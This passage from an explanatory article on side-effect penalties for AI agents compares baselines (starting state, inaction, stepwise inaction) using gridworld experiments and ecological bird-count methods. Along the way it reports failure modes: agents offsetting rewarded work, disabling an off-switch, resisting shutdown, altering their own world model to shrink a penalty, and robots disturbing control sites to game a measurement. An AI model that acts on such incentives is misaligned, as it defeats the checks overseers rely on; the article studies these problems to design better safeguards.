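The robots can also overreact if they all respond to the same penalty at once. Suppose λ is 0.2 and each robot is penalized for its full effect based on the previous day's traffic. All ten take the detour, so the loss falls to 21.5 minutes and the penalty disappears. The next day, all ten go back to the short route. A shared booking system would avoid this. It could allow 43 close passes a day and send the other 37 on the detour, for a loss of 47.8 minutes. The detours would take 148 minutes of robot time, compared with 320 if every pass were a detour. If the robots can't communicate, each could have a fixed allowance of 4.8 minutes per bird, enough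 for four close passes and four detours.

The limit has to apply to the flock, not to each robot. Otherwise an operator could meet it by dividing the same 80 passes among more machines, or by restarting a robot's software to reset its count. *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems* quotes a warning from US environmental regulators that the worst damage may come from many actions that each have minor effects. A related paper, *The combined effects of multiple stressors in an endangered, long‐lived species*, supports judging the total risk to a population instead of what each new project adds, and then looking for the pressures that people can feasibly reduce. On the tidal flat, that might mean moving a footpath instead of rerouting the robots.

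A robot's camera doesn't show how often the birds have already flown that day, so the robot has to record this or receive it from another source. With a daily limit, it needs the flock's total loss so far and the time left to feed. With a decaying burden, it needs only the latest value of L and the time of the last update, because L already includes the effect of earlier disturbances. In either case, these values have to be part of the state the robot uses to make decisions. Otherwise it can't distinguish a fresh flock from an exhausted one, or learn to treat them differently.

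The total should also include disturbance by people and dogs, whose movements aren't reported. If walkers already take 20 minutes a day from each bird, the robots can take only 28 minutes instead of 48, and can make 10 close passes instead of 43.

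## The baselines used in AI penalties

Walkers, dogs and the rising tide move birds off a tidal flat, but a robot should be penalised only for the birds it moves itself. To separate the robot's effects from these others, the designer has to choose a baseline. AI researchers mostly use one of three, and each can lead an agent to behave in unwanted ways.

### The three baselines

Let s(t) be the state of the world at step t, and let I(s) be the state that would follow s one step later if the agent did nothing. The baseline at step t, written b(t), is then one of these:

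| Baseline | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | b(t) = s(0) | The world as the agent found it |
| Inaction | b(t) = s(0) after applying I t times | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | b(t) = I(s(t − 1)) | The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action |

Suppose that 50 birds are feeding and the tide makes two leave every minute. In the first minute a robot frightens off another ten, which don't come back, and after that it disturbs nothing. A penalty that counts missing birds once a minute gives these results:

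| Baseline | Missing birds after 1 minute | Missing birds after 5 minutes | Sum of the five counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 12 | 20 | 80 |
| Inaction | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Stepwise inaction | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A starting-state baseline also penalizes the robot for changes caused by the tide. An inaction baseline excludes those changes but counts the same ten birds every minute, while a stepwise inaction baseline counts them only once.

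Turner and colleagues, who introduced stepwise inaction, point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about why the world is in good order. The starting state suits a world that people have already put in order. Inaction suits a world that would become orderly if left alone, and stepwise inaction suits a world in which people and natural processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

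### Sushi, a vase and an open door

Krakovna and colleagues built the conveyor-belt restaurant to show a problem with using the starting state as the baseline. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the plate of sushi off the belt. But if the diner eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, and the agent receives a penalty. The agent therefore takes the plate away, and the researchers call this *interference*.

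In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues define interference more exactly. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effect term is left. If any policy then scores higher than the default policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. They work through a world with two states, "before" and "after", in which an irreversible event happens unless the agent prevents it. With a future-task bonus and no baseline, preventing the event pays if

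F(before) > (1 − γ) × F(after)

where F is the probability that a future task will require that state. If γ is 0.99, the agent prevents the event unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to require "after" as "before". The threshold is so high because an agent in "before" can still move to "after" when it needs to, but can't go back. In the sushi test, an agent that estimated the bonus with a neural network interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with an inaction baseline.

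The inaction baseline works here because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates a problem in another test, where the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent can reduce the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

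Suppose the rescue earns 50 points, as in the experiment, and the penalty with an inaction baseline deducts 1 point for each later step with a whole vase. If 18 steps remain, an agent that stays put finishes with 32 points, while one that lets the vase break after two steps finishes with 48. With stepwise inaction, the agent loses 1 point for the rescue and none afterwards, so it finishes with 49, and it would lose another point by putting the vase back. With an inaction baseline, a robot that clears geese from a runway could also have an incentive to undo its work, and might lure them back once it had its reward.

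The stepwise inaction baseline fails when the agent should undo something. Krakovna and her co-authors describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under a penalty that accounts for future effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With an inaction baseline, it would have a reason to close the door, because the vase stays whole in a world where the agent never opened it.

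A robot that parks beside a nest could cause a similar problem. The parent flies off and stays away while the robot is there, so the eggs cool. If doing nothing means staying parked, the empty nest soon becomes the baseline, and the penalty gives the robot no reason to back away.

### DeepMind's comparison

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind tested every combination of the three baselines with three deviation measures: *unreachability*, relative reachability and attainable utility. Unreachability depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. In the discounted versions, even a reversible change counted if it made some states slower to reach. Some versions counted only losses, and others counted any change.

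| Test and desired behaviour | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi: leave the plate alone | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Vase: rescue it and stay put | Undiscounted unreachability; undiscounted relative reachability, losses only | Pass | Pass | Pass |
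| Vase | Discounted unreachability and relative reachability; any measure that counts all changes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Vase | Discounted attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Mixed | Pass |
| Box: keep it out of the corner | Unreachability | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, explains that the team designed the belt tests so that an agent without a penalty would behave correctly. Such an agent scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, where 1 is the best behaviour. A failure in these tests therefore means the penalty made the agent worse.

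Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and has no influence. In the vase test, some measures avoid offsetting because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible. These measures don't penalize the rescue, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

Relative reachability and attainable utility gave the best results overall when used with the stepwise inaction baseline, as did undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. This last combination ignores every reversible change, so it would be a poor choice for penalizing wildlife disturbance. Making a flock fly up and land again a minute later would add no penalty, however often the AI did it.

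Turner and colleagues got similar results by changing one part of AUP at a time. With an inaction baseline instead of stepwise inaction, AUP failed only the vase test. With a starting-state baseline, it stopped a pallet that was already on its way to someone and disabled an off-switch. But in DeepMind's experiments, every agent with a starting-state penalty left the switch alone. DeepMind's researchers think this was probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. Turner's team attribute their agent's failure to effects that appear only later.

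### Effects that arrive later

The simplest form of stepwise inaction compares the state one step after each action with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped that action. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the penalty never includes the broken vase.

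Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step. With a discount factor of γ, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) and disabling it one step later is worth γ/(1 − γ), a difference of exactly 1. With the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments, a comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250.

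The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The agent simulates doing nothing for many steps, once from the state after its action and once from the state it would have reached by skipping that action. It then compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues combine all the simulated steps into one number:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × [V(0) + γV(1) + γ²V(2) + …]

where V(k) is the value of the state after k steps of doing nothing. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent puts a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later. V is 1 while the agent could still save the vase and 0 once it has broken. The rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, compared with 1 if the agent had left the vase alone. The penalty can therefore include the difference of 0.81 while the vase is still whole. Turner's team compared the two futures only at the ninth step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens afterwards.

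Rollouts require a model that predicts what will happen when the agent does nothing. In DeepMind's first experiments, the agent had a perfect model, and the method of calculating rollouts assumed a deterministic environment. In the 2020 experiments, which used an inaction baseline without rollouts, the agent learned its model from the times it had done nothing. Where it had no such experience, it assumed that nothing would change. The learned model worked about as well as a perfect one in the gridworlds tested, but on a tidal flat, an agent without that experience would wrongly predict that the water level would stay the same.

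Lindner and colleagues object that an inaction rollout assumes the agent will never act again. If a robot jumps, it doesn't prepare to land in the simulation, so the penalty includes a fall that wouldn't really happen. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

Lindner and colleagues also warn about environments where small changes spread, as they do in the weather. Almost any action there leads to a very different future from doing nothing. A high penalty weight stops the agent from acting at all, while a low one allows real damage along with the chance differences. It might help to compare the probabilities of outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, instead of two particular futures, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty based on this idea.

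Naiff and Goel add that the agent calculates its penalty with its own model of the world. The agent could therefore lower the penalty by changing the model until its actions seemed to make little difference. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem.

### The trade-off between desirable properties

Even with rollouts, an agent with a stepwise baseline has no reason to close the door. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a blog post that Krakovna published under her username, traces this to a more general conflict. In another of her examples, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination. If it then does nothing, it runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The car is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. The collision is then the default, so the car would probably be penalized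 again for braking.

Braking and closing the door are both forms of offsetting, and both are desirable. An agent should undo an effect that was only a means to its task, such as the open door, and keep one that was the purpose of the task, such as the rescued vase. None of the three baselines does everything we want:

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Gives a reason to close the door | Leaves the rescued vase alone |
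| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | No | Yes |

Vika would use inaction as the baseline and rely on the task reward to protect the vase. The designer would give the reward for every step in which the vase is whole, instead of once for the rescue. In the earlier example, 3 points a step would outweigh the penalty of 1, so the agent would leave the vase where it was. If the designer can't change the reward in this way and the agent earns it only rarely, the baseline could restart from the current state whenever the agent earns some reward.

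Inaction is also harder to use in practice because its penalty depends on how much time has passed, so the agent can't calculate it from the previous state alone, as it can with stepwise inaction. Vika suggests comparing the world with one randomly chosen moment from the future in which the agent does nothing. Alternatively, the agent could receive a single penalty at the start for its whole plan, but this requires a complete model of the environment.

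Lindner and colleagues doubt that changing the reward solves the problem. A reward high enough to protect the finished task may also be high enough to make the agent ignore any harm that the finished state causes. Some tasks have no end point, and the agent earns rewards as it goes along. An agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished a task also has a new reason to resist being switched off.

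One proposal uses a causal graph, a diagram of what leads to what. The penalty would discourage the agent from undoing anything that follows from reaching its goal, such as the vase staying whole, but let it undo everything else. This requires a task with a clear goal and a graph of how the agent affects its surroundings. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects, was still an unsolved problem.

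Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps together and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that long. This gives the agent a reason to close a door it has opened before the period ends, but no reason to reverse what it did long ago. They think reversing old changes is more dangerous because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. Similarly, a robot that left a marker post on a beach last year shouldn't remove it once terns are nesting around it. The compromise still misses any harm that appears after the planning period.

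In the comments on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the designer also needs to specify what the changes mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon that flies off the road is fine. Vika replied that the deviation measure can distinguish these cases because killing a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon. Koen Holtman doubted that counting lost options could capture how people value humans, pigeons and cats. Vika replied that an agent might learn some of this by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner thought that a penalty without information about human values might prevent an AI from seizing power, but that fully solving the problem of ordinary side effects would require that information.

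Armstrong also argued that stepwise inaction makes an agent inconsistent over time. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* defines this as being willing to give up reward now to restrict one's later choices. For example, an agent penalized for changing what it could achieve might accept one penalty for limiting its own options, then act more freely because it has less left to change. Such an agent could also lose reward to its surroundings and gain nothing.

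### When doing nothing is dangerous or undefined

A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car with a stepwise baseline would therefore get no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Measuring from the starting state instead doesn't necessarily help. Lindner and colleagues note that if the car takes over from a human driver on a motorway, it is already moving in the starting state.

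Krakovna observed in 2018 that a do-nothing action is not always available or meaningful. For a drone above a colony of terns, doing nothing could mean hovering, landing or switching off the motors, and each would affect the birds differently. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the choice by imagining that nobody ever switched the AI on, but this is hard to turn into a policy an agent could simulate.

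Doing nothing can also be safe for the agent but harm someone else. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, simulated a person trapped in a large vat that an agent can smash. In the simplest layout, an agent with no penalty smashed the vat on its way to the goal, freeing the person 98.7% of the time. With a side-effect penalty, it left the vat intact, and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Adding a reward for empathy, based on the agent imagining itself in the person's place, raised the rate to 99.8%.

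A designer could use a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, as the baseline instead of doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues say that this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they consider safe baselines for continuous control tasks an open problem. Overman and Bayati's cautious fallback is a policy of this kind. Turner suggested in his comments on Vika's post that designers could train a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens.

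These proposals change the meaning of the penalty. Vika and her DeepMind colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, not what should happen, so that an agent isn't penalized for events it didn't cause. If the baseline is a careful driver's behavior, the agent is penalized for departing from it, even where a world without the car would have been better still.

Using an ideal world as the baseline is riskier. Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, notes that an agent can always achieve a do-nothing baseline but may be unable to achieve a good world. If it can't, it would trade one shortfall against another in ways we might not like. In his example, an AI takes control of everyone's brains because this brings all the other variables closer to their targets.

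*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes another option, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. For a wildlife drone, that would be the result of leaving every decision to a human pilot. This baseline is easy to understand, but it would include all the disturbance that the pilot causes.

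### A world without the agent

Marklund and colleagues use a baseline to judge how well an agent performs, not to calculate a penalty. Their *baseline value* is the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent, and they count anything lower as detrimental. They treat the agent's absence as a separate course of events rather than an action it could take, because people keep working without the agent and usually improve the world.

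A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline value, but this is hardly a catastrophe. To measure how bad a result is, Marklund and colleagues add *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. A performance V is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

Calculating these values requires knowing what people want, or at least how likely they are to want various things. A side-effect penalty is supposed to work without that knowledge, so the definition is better suited to testing a penalty than to replacing one.

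In the gridworld example, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the good state that people have already created and 3.7 from improvements they will probably make later. An agent that froze this world in its starting state would score about 4.1. Under the formula, that outcome is catastrophic to degree 0.47, but its penalty would be zero under the starting-state baseline.

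## Estimating a baseline from field data

An agent that uses an inaction baseline has to predict what would happen if it did nothing. This is hard on a tidal flat, where the weather, the food supply and the number of walkers keep changing. Ecologists face the same problem when they want to know how a wind farm or a new footpath affected the local birds. They usually use counts made at other times or in other places to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

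### Three answers from four counts

Suppose robots start crossing a tidal flat, and observers count the birds there the winter before and the winter after. They also count birds at a *control site*, a similar flat that no robot visits.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat with robots | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Control flat | 180 | 160 | −20 |

A *before-after* comparison ignores the control flat and gives a loss of 50 birds. It blames the robots for everything else that happened between the two winters, such as a poor breeding season. A *control-impact* comparison ignores the first winter and gives a loss of 10, the difference between 160 and 150. But the robots' flat had 20 more birds to begin with, and this hides part of the loss. The *before-after-control-impact* design, or BACI, uses all four counts:

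effect = (150 − 200) − (160 − 180) = −30

Without the robots, their flat would presumably also have lost 20 birds, leaving 180, which is the estimated inaction baseline. The flat now has 30 fewer birds than that.

Economists call this calculation "difference in differences". *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs* (Christie, Abecasis and colleagues, 2020) explains that it assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the control site changes by as much as the disturbed site would have changed without the disturbance. Nobody can check this directly once the robots have arrived. Observers can check whether bird counts at the two flats rose and fell together in earlier winters, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. If the cockles failed only at the control flat, the robots' flat might have lost just 5 birds without the robots. The robots would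 then have caused a loss of 45, but BACI would still give 30.

The designer also has to decide whether to assume that both flats would have lost the same number of birds or the same percentage. The control flat lost 20 birds, or 11%. If the robots' flat would have lost the same percentage, the baseline is about 178 instead of 180, a small difference. But if the control flat were ten times as large and fell from 1,800 birds to 1,600, subtracting its loss of 200 would give a baseline of zero for the robots' flat, and the BACI estimate would be that the robots added 150 birds. Percentages make more sense when the sites differ greatly in size.

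### Why one control site is rarely enough

Underwood (1994), in *On beyond BACI*, calls conclusions from a single control location "illogical". Two flats can change by different amounts for many reasons, and a single control doesn't show how large such differences usually are. Underwood recommends comparing the disturbed site with several controls.

Suppose there are five control flats, and their bird counts change by −15, −18, −20, −22 and −25. The average change is −20, so the BACI estimate of the robots' effect is still a loss of 30 birds. The count at the robots' flat fell by 50, twice the largest fall at any control, so something unusual probably happened there. If the control counts had instead changed by +5, −10, −20, −30 and −45, the average and the BACI estimate would be the same, but the loss of 30 could easily be chance, because one control flat lost nearly as many birds as the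 robots' flat.

Some ecologists reject this criticism because they use a control site to predict what the disturbed site would have been like without the disturbance, not as one arm of an experiment. On that view, one control could be enough if it has a long record of changing in the same way as the disturbed site. Either way, analysts need to know how much the two sites diverge when neither is disturbed.

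Averages can also miss a disturbance. Underwood's earlier paper *Beyond BACI* (1991) points out that human activity may change how much a population varies without changing its long-run average. If a flat that always held 150 birds now holds 50 when the robots are working and 250 when they aren't, its average could still be 150. A BACI comparison of averages would then show no effect, so the observers would need to count often enough to see the swings.

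### Birds that move to the control site

A control can also give the wrong baseline if the disturbed animals move there. Suppose 10 of the 160 birds on the control flat had fled from the robots. Without them, the control would have fallen from 180 to 150, a loss of 30, and the baseline for the robots' flat would have been 170. The robots displaced 20 birds, but BACI gives 30 because it counts ten of them twice, once as missing from one flat and again as present on the other. If there were five controls and the same ten birds had moved to any of them, the average control count would have risen by only 2, and BACI would have overstated the displacement by 2 birds instead of 10.

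Moving the control farther away helps, but it is hard to know how far is enough. *Estimating offsets for avian displacement effects of anthropogenic impacts* cites a study of grassland birds in which 87% of the significant displacement lay within 300 metres of a wind turbine. A control beyond 300 metres would therefore be mostly free of direct disturbance. But the figure only covers where the birds left, and they could have settled a kilometre away. If the control is too close, the robots may disturb it too, as may have happened on the reef where the underwater vehicle stayed near the fish. Both sites then lose animals, which makes the estimated effect too small rather than too large.

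In *Beyond Local Footprints*, Mercker, Peschko and colleagues (2026) tried to account for displacement directly. They used autumn counts of common murres, a seabird, made from ships and aircraft in the German North Sea between 2003 and 2019. They first simulated how the birds would spread out to avoid wind farms if their total number stayed the same. They then fitted a statistical model to the counts, which included this simulated movement and the birds' distance from the nearest wind farm. By comparing the model's predictions with and without wind farms, they estimated that those built by 2019 had reduced the number of murres in German waters by 18.3%.

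That figure includes birds that moved to other countries' waters, so it doesn't measure deaths. It also depends on assumptions about how murres move. Simply comparing birds near a wind farm with birds farther away avoids those assumptions, but it can't show how many birds have left the whole area, and it would count displaced birds as part of the normal population wherever they had settled.

### How much the choice of design matters

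Wauchope, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Protected areas have a mixed impact on waterbirds, but management helps*, compared the three designs on real counts. They classified the effect of protecting a wetland on each waterbird population (one species at one site) as positive, negative or absent. For the comparisons with control sites, they matched protected populations to similar unprotected ones. The table shows how often the simpler designs disagreed with BACI in the main analysis.

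| | Before-after | Control comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Populations also analysed with BACI | 6,006 | 3,609 |
| Different result from BACI | 37% | 50% |
| Apparent benefits that BACI did not confirm | 41% | 57% |
| Apparent harms that BACI did not confirm | 63% | 92% |

More than nine in ten of the harms in the control comparison disappeared when the researchers accounted for the years before protection. A penalty based on that comparison would have punished the wetlands' managers mostly for differences that BACI didn't attribute to protection. BACI still attributed negative effects to protection in 21% of populations and positive effects in 27%. Wauchope and her co-authors treat the BACI result as correct, but they had no experiment to confirm it.

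Christie, Amano and colleagues (2019), in *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses*, simulated animal populations before and after a disturbance, so they knew its true effect. They based the differences between sites and years on 47 ecological datasets. They then checked how often each study design got the direction of the effect right, and how often its estimate was also within 30% of the true effect.

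| Design | Right direction (about) | Also within 30% (at least) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BACI | 94% | 65.6% |
| Random choice of disturbed sites, counts afterwards only | 91% | 51.3% |
| Before-after | 76% | 22.4% |
| Control-impact | 75% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed site only, counts afterwards only | 50% | 9.3% |

Increasing the number of sites of each kind from 2 to 50 raised BACI's score for accuracy within 30% by 26.7 percentage points, but raised the before-after and control-impact scores by at most 0.3 points. Extra sites made the estimates from these two simpler designs more consistent but left them centred on the wrong value. The simpler designs were also about twice as likely to understate the effect as to overstate it, so a penalty based on them would more often be too low than too high.

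But the simulation favours BACI. Christie and his co-authors defined the true effect as the change at disturbed sites minus the change at control sites, which is what BACI calculates. BACI's assumption of parallel trends therefore held by definition, and the 65.6% measures how well BACI can do when that assumption is true. Even so, with only two disturbed and two control sites, about 45% of its estimates could not rule out an effect of zero.

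The later study by Christie, Abecasis and colleagues analysed each of 49 real environmental datasets as if it came from different study designs. In the datasets without random assignment, the typical bias was 0.017 for difference in differences, 0.091 for control-impact and 0.645 for before-after. True effects were typically about 0.70 on the same scale, so the error in a before-after comparison could be nearly as large as the effect itself. Before-after did slightly better than control-impact in the simulation but much worse here, which suggests that which is more accurate depends on whether conditions vary more between sites or between years. The exact figures rely on a statistical model that assumes each design's errors average out to zero. The researchers also checked 4,260 conservation studies and found that only 23% had used BACI or a randomised design.

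The newest comparison, *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems* (Haristoy, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026), combined 1,284 results from 53 experiments in which researchers reduced a stream's flow. Effects in BACI experiments were about 2.1 times as large as in before-after experiments and 1.7 times as large as in control-impact ones. But different teams ran these experiments on different streams, so some of the gap may come from differences in what they studied. The analysis also ignored whether each effect was an increase or a decrease. Its results are consistent with the simulation's finding that simpler designs tend to understate effects, but they don't show that a designer could correct a before-after estimate by doubling it.

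### Reference conditions

A BACI estimate of 30 lost birds doesn't show whether a flat with 150 birds is in a good state. The flat might have held 600 before people built a harbour beside it. To judge a site's state, regulators compare it with a *reference condition*, a standard that somebody has chosen. In its guidance, the Queensland Government prefers control sites for checking compliance with the rules and uses reference sites to set water quality objectives.

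River managers use several kinds of reference. A *minimally disturbed* reference comes from similar sites that people have hardly affected. A *historical* reference describes the same site at an earlier date, and a *best attainable* reference describes what good management could achieve there now. According to the Queensland guidance, very few pristine places remain, so officials often have to use the best sites available.

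EU law requires each country to identify the least-affected communities of river animals for each type of river. Officials then calculate an *ecological quality ratio*:

quality ratio = observed value / value expected from the reference

A ratio near 1 means the river resembles its reference, and a ratio near 0 means it is badly degraded. The table applies the same formula to the tidal flat, using invented reference values.

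| Reference | Birds expected | Ratio with 150 birds | Fall in the ratio when robots displace 30 birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical | 600 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Minimally disturbed | 400 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Best attainable | 250 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The robots displace the same 30 birds in every row, but if the penalty is proportional to the fall in the ratio, it is more than twice as large under the best attainable reference as under the historical one. A designer who chose the historical reference because it seemed stricter would therefore lower the penalty for each bird displaced, unless they raised the penalty weight λ to compensate.

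References also change how researchers interpret trends. Sinclair, Cortés-Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Broad-scale evaluations of biodiversity change need reference comparisons*, analysed 4,062 records of river invertebrates from 23 European countries between 1971 and 2024. Many studies use the earliest years of a record as the baseline, but a river may already have been polluted and lost its sensitive species by then, and tougher species may arrive as it gets worse. Where quality ratios fell only slightly, the number of kinds of invertebrate rose by up to 0.4% a year. A researcher who compared each river only with its own first years might have mistaken this for an improvement.

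### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described *shifting baseline syndrome*, in which a standard gets worse without anyone deciding to lower it. Scientists in each generation tend to treat the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal. By the time the next generation starts, the stocks have shrunk, and that generation treats the smaller stocks as normal.

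Suppose a flat starts with 1,000 birds and loses 2% of them every year. Over a 30-year career, an ecologist would see the number fall to 545, a loss of 45%. Her successor would start from 545 and see it fall to 298, and the next would see it fall to 162. Each would report a loss of 45%, although the flat would have lost 84% of its birds in total.

Monitoring records often don't go back far enough to prevent this. In *Setting temporal baselines for biodiversity*, Mihoub, Henle and colleagues (2017) found that only about 12.5% of European monitoring schemes started before 1950, and about half in 1990 or later. By the time most schemes began, major pressures on wildlife had already passed half of their present level. A baseline drawn from these records would therefore understate the total harm. Mihoub and colleagues suggest also using archaeological and historical evidence, though it will rarely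 be as precise as a bird count.

A baseline can also come from an unrepresentative year. The review *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons* criticises schemes, such as the UK's Biodiversity Net Gain rules, that measure all later change against a single year. If the survey on the tidal flat fell in an unusually good winter, the count would probably drop the following year whether or not any robots came. Counting every few years is risky too. *Robust estimates of biodiversity change require high-resolution time series* reports that cutting surveys from every year to every six years changed the estimated trend in abundance at a site by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, while the average trend across all sites was only 0.37% a year.

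### Using field baselines in a penalty

A control site gives an AI designer an inaction baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own model of the world. The agent doesn't have to simulate the tide, the cockles or the breeding season, because these also affect the birds at the control site. The designer also doesn't have to define "doing nothing" for a drone in mid-air, because the control site has no drone.

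The agent could still tamper with the measurement. If the robots scared ten birds off the control flat, the count there would fall from 160 to 150 and the BACI estimate would drop from 30 lost birds to 20. If those ten birds then settled on the robots' own flat, the estimate would drop to 10. A penalty based on BACI would therefore give an agent that plans ahead a reason to disturb more birds. The operator should use several control sites and keep the robots physically away from them. The penalty also has the same offsetting problem as the inaction baseline.

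BACI results arrive too late to guide a robot during a crossing. A designer could use the response curve to set the penalty for each pass, then correct it with the BACI results at the end of the season. If the curve predicted that 20 birds would leave the flat and BACI showed that 30 had, the designer could multiply the penalty by 1.5. This correction depends on the quality of the controls. It would also include the effect of anything else that changed only at the robots' flat, such as a footpath that opened the same autumn.

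Unlike wind-farm builders, robot operators can separate the robots' effect on birds from the footpath's by switching the robots off. They could toss a coin each Sunday to decide whether the robots work that week. The footpath would then affect working and idle weeks about equally, so over enough weeks the difference in bird numbers between them would come from the robots. In the randomised datasets that Christie, Abecasis and colleagues analysed, comparisons with a control had almost no bias. The method fails if birds stay away for weeks after a disturbance, because the idle weeks would then have few birds too. In that case, operators would do better to choose at random which of several flats the robots use all winter.

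A historical reference works more like a target than a baseline. If it is 600 birds and the flat has 150, the robots are penalized for 450 missing birds, although they displaced only 30. This gives them a reason to bring in more birds by any available means, such as scattering food or chasing walkers and falcons off the flat. A starting-state baseline can cause the same interference, and a historical reference is in effect a starting state from before the robots existed. An inaction baseline that counted only losses would stop rewarding the robots for adding birds once the flat had 180, the number it would have without them. The historical reference also doesn't make the robots more careful if the penalty is proportional to the number missing, because displacing 30 birds adds 30 to the total whether the reference is 600 or 400.

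Updating the baseline every day causes the opposite problem. Suppose the robots permanently drive away 1% of the remaining birds each day. After 100 days, a flock of 200 has fallen to 73. The flat never loses more than two birds in a day, so a penalty that ignores daily changes below 5% would always be zero. Even without that threshold, the penalty would count each of the 127 lost birds only once. A penalty that used an inaction baseline and counted the missing birds every day would total about 7,400 bird-days.

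The stepwise inaction baseline shares this weakness. Tong and colleagues chose it partly because it doesn't penalise a single action many times. That makes sense for a vase, which breaks once, but a bird that can't return to its feeding ground loses food every day. If the penalty applies only once, when the bird leaves, it is the same whether the bird loses an afternoon of feeding or a whole winter.

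### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline depends on the question. On the invented flat, the robots are responsible for about 30 missing birds, and a penalty for their side effects should cover only those. Whether 150 birds is acceptable is a question for everyone who uses the flat, including walkers and boat owners. Restoring the flat to 250 or 600 birds is a separate task that somebody must choose and pay for. If the land manager wants robots to help, restoration should be part of their task reward, with its own restrictions on how they do it.

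| Question | Baseline | Data needed | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did the latest pass cause? | The same flat just before the pass | Counts shortly before and after each pass | Misses losses that build up slowly or last a long time |
| What did this agent cause over a season? | BACI with several control sites, or randomly chosen periods without the agent | Repeated counts at every site, starting well before the agent arrives | Displaced animals move to the controls, or something else changes only at the agent's site |
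| Is the total disturbance acceptable? | Minimally disturbed sites of the same type | Surveys of comparable sites, and a limit that somebody has chosen | Doesn't show who caused the shortfall, and the reference sites may already have lost their timid animals |
| Should somebody repair past damage? | Historical or best attainable condition | Old records, or evidence of what restoration can achieve | Records begin after most of the damage, and an agent penalised for the shortfall may interfere |

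## Applying the method to software agents and people

The ecologists' method relies on a reaction that an observer can count, such as a bird taking off when a robot frightens it. A settings file doesn't react when an agent edits it, and the person whose program depends on that file may be away at the time. To use the method here, a designer has to find something else that responds and check that the response means harm.

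### Four conditions for borrowing the method

The field studies suggest four conditions for a penalty based on measured responses. These conditions are inferred from the studies and are not a published test.

1. The affected party shows a response.
2. The agent doesn't control the reading.
3. Somebody has tied the response to harm.
4. Somebody can count the exposure.

Wildlife measures only partly meet these conditions. A kittiwake may sit still while its heart races, and a drone that counts raised heads with its own camera could lower the count by pointing the camera elsewhere. Few studies have linked animals' responses to deaths or failed nests, and robots' records of animals' exposure to disturbance leave out walkers and dogs.

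The table applies the same conditions to an agent that edits shared files and an assistant that interrupts people at work. The entries are also inferences.

| Condition | Agent that edits shared files | Assistant that interrupts people |
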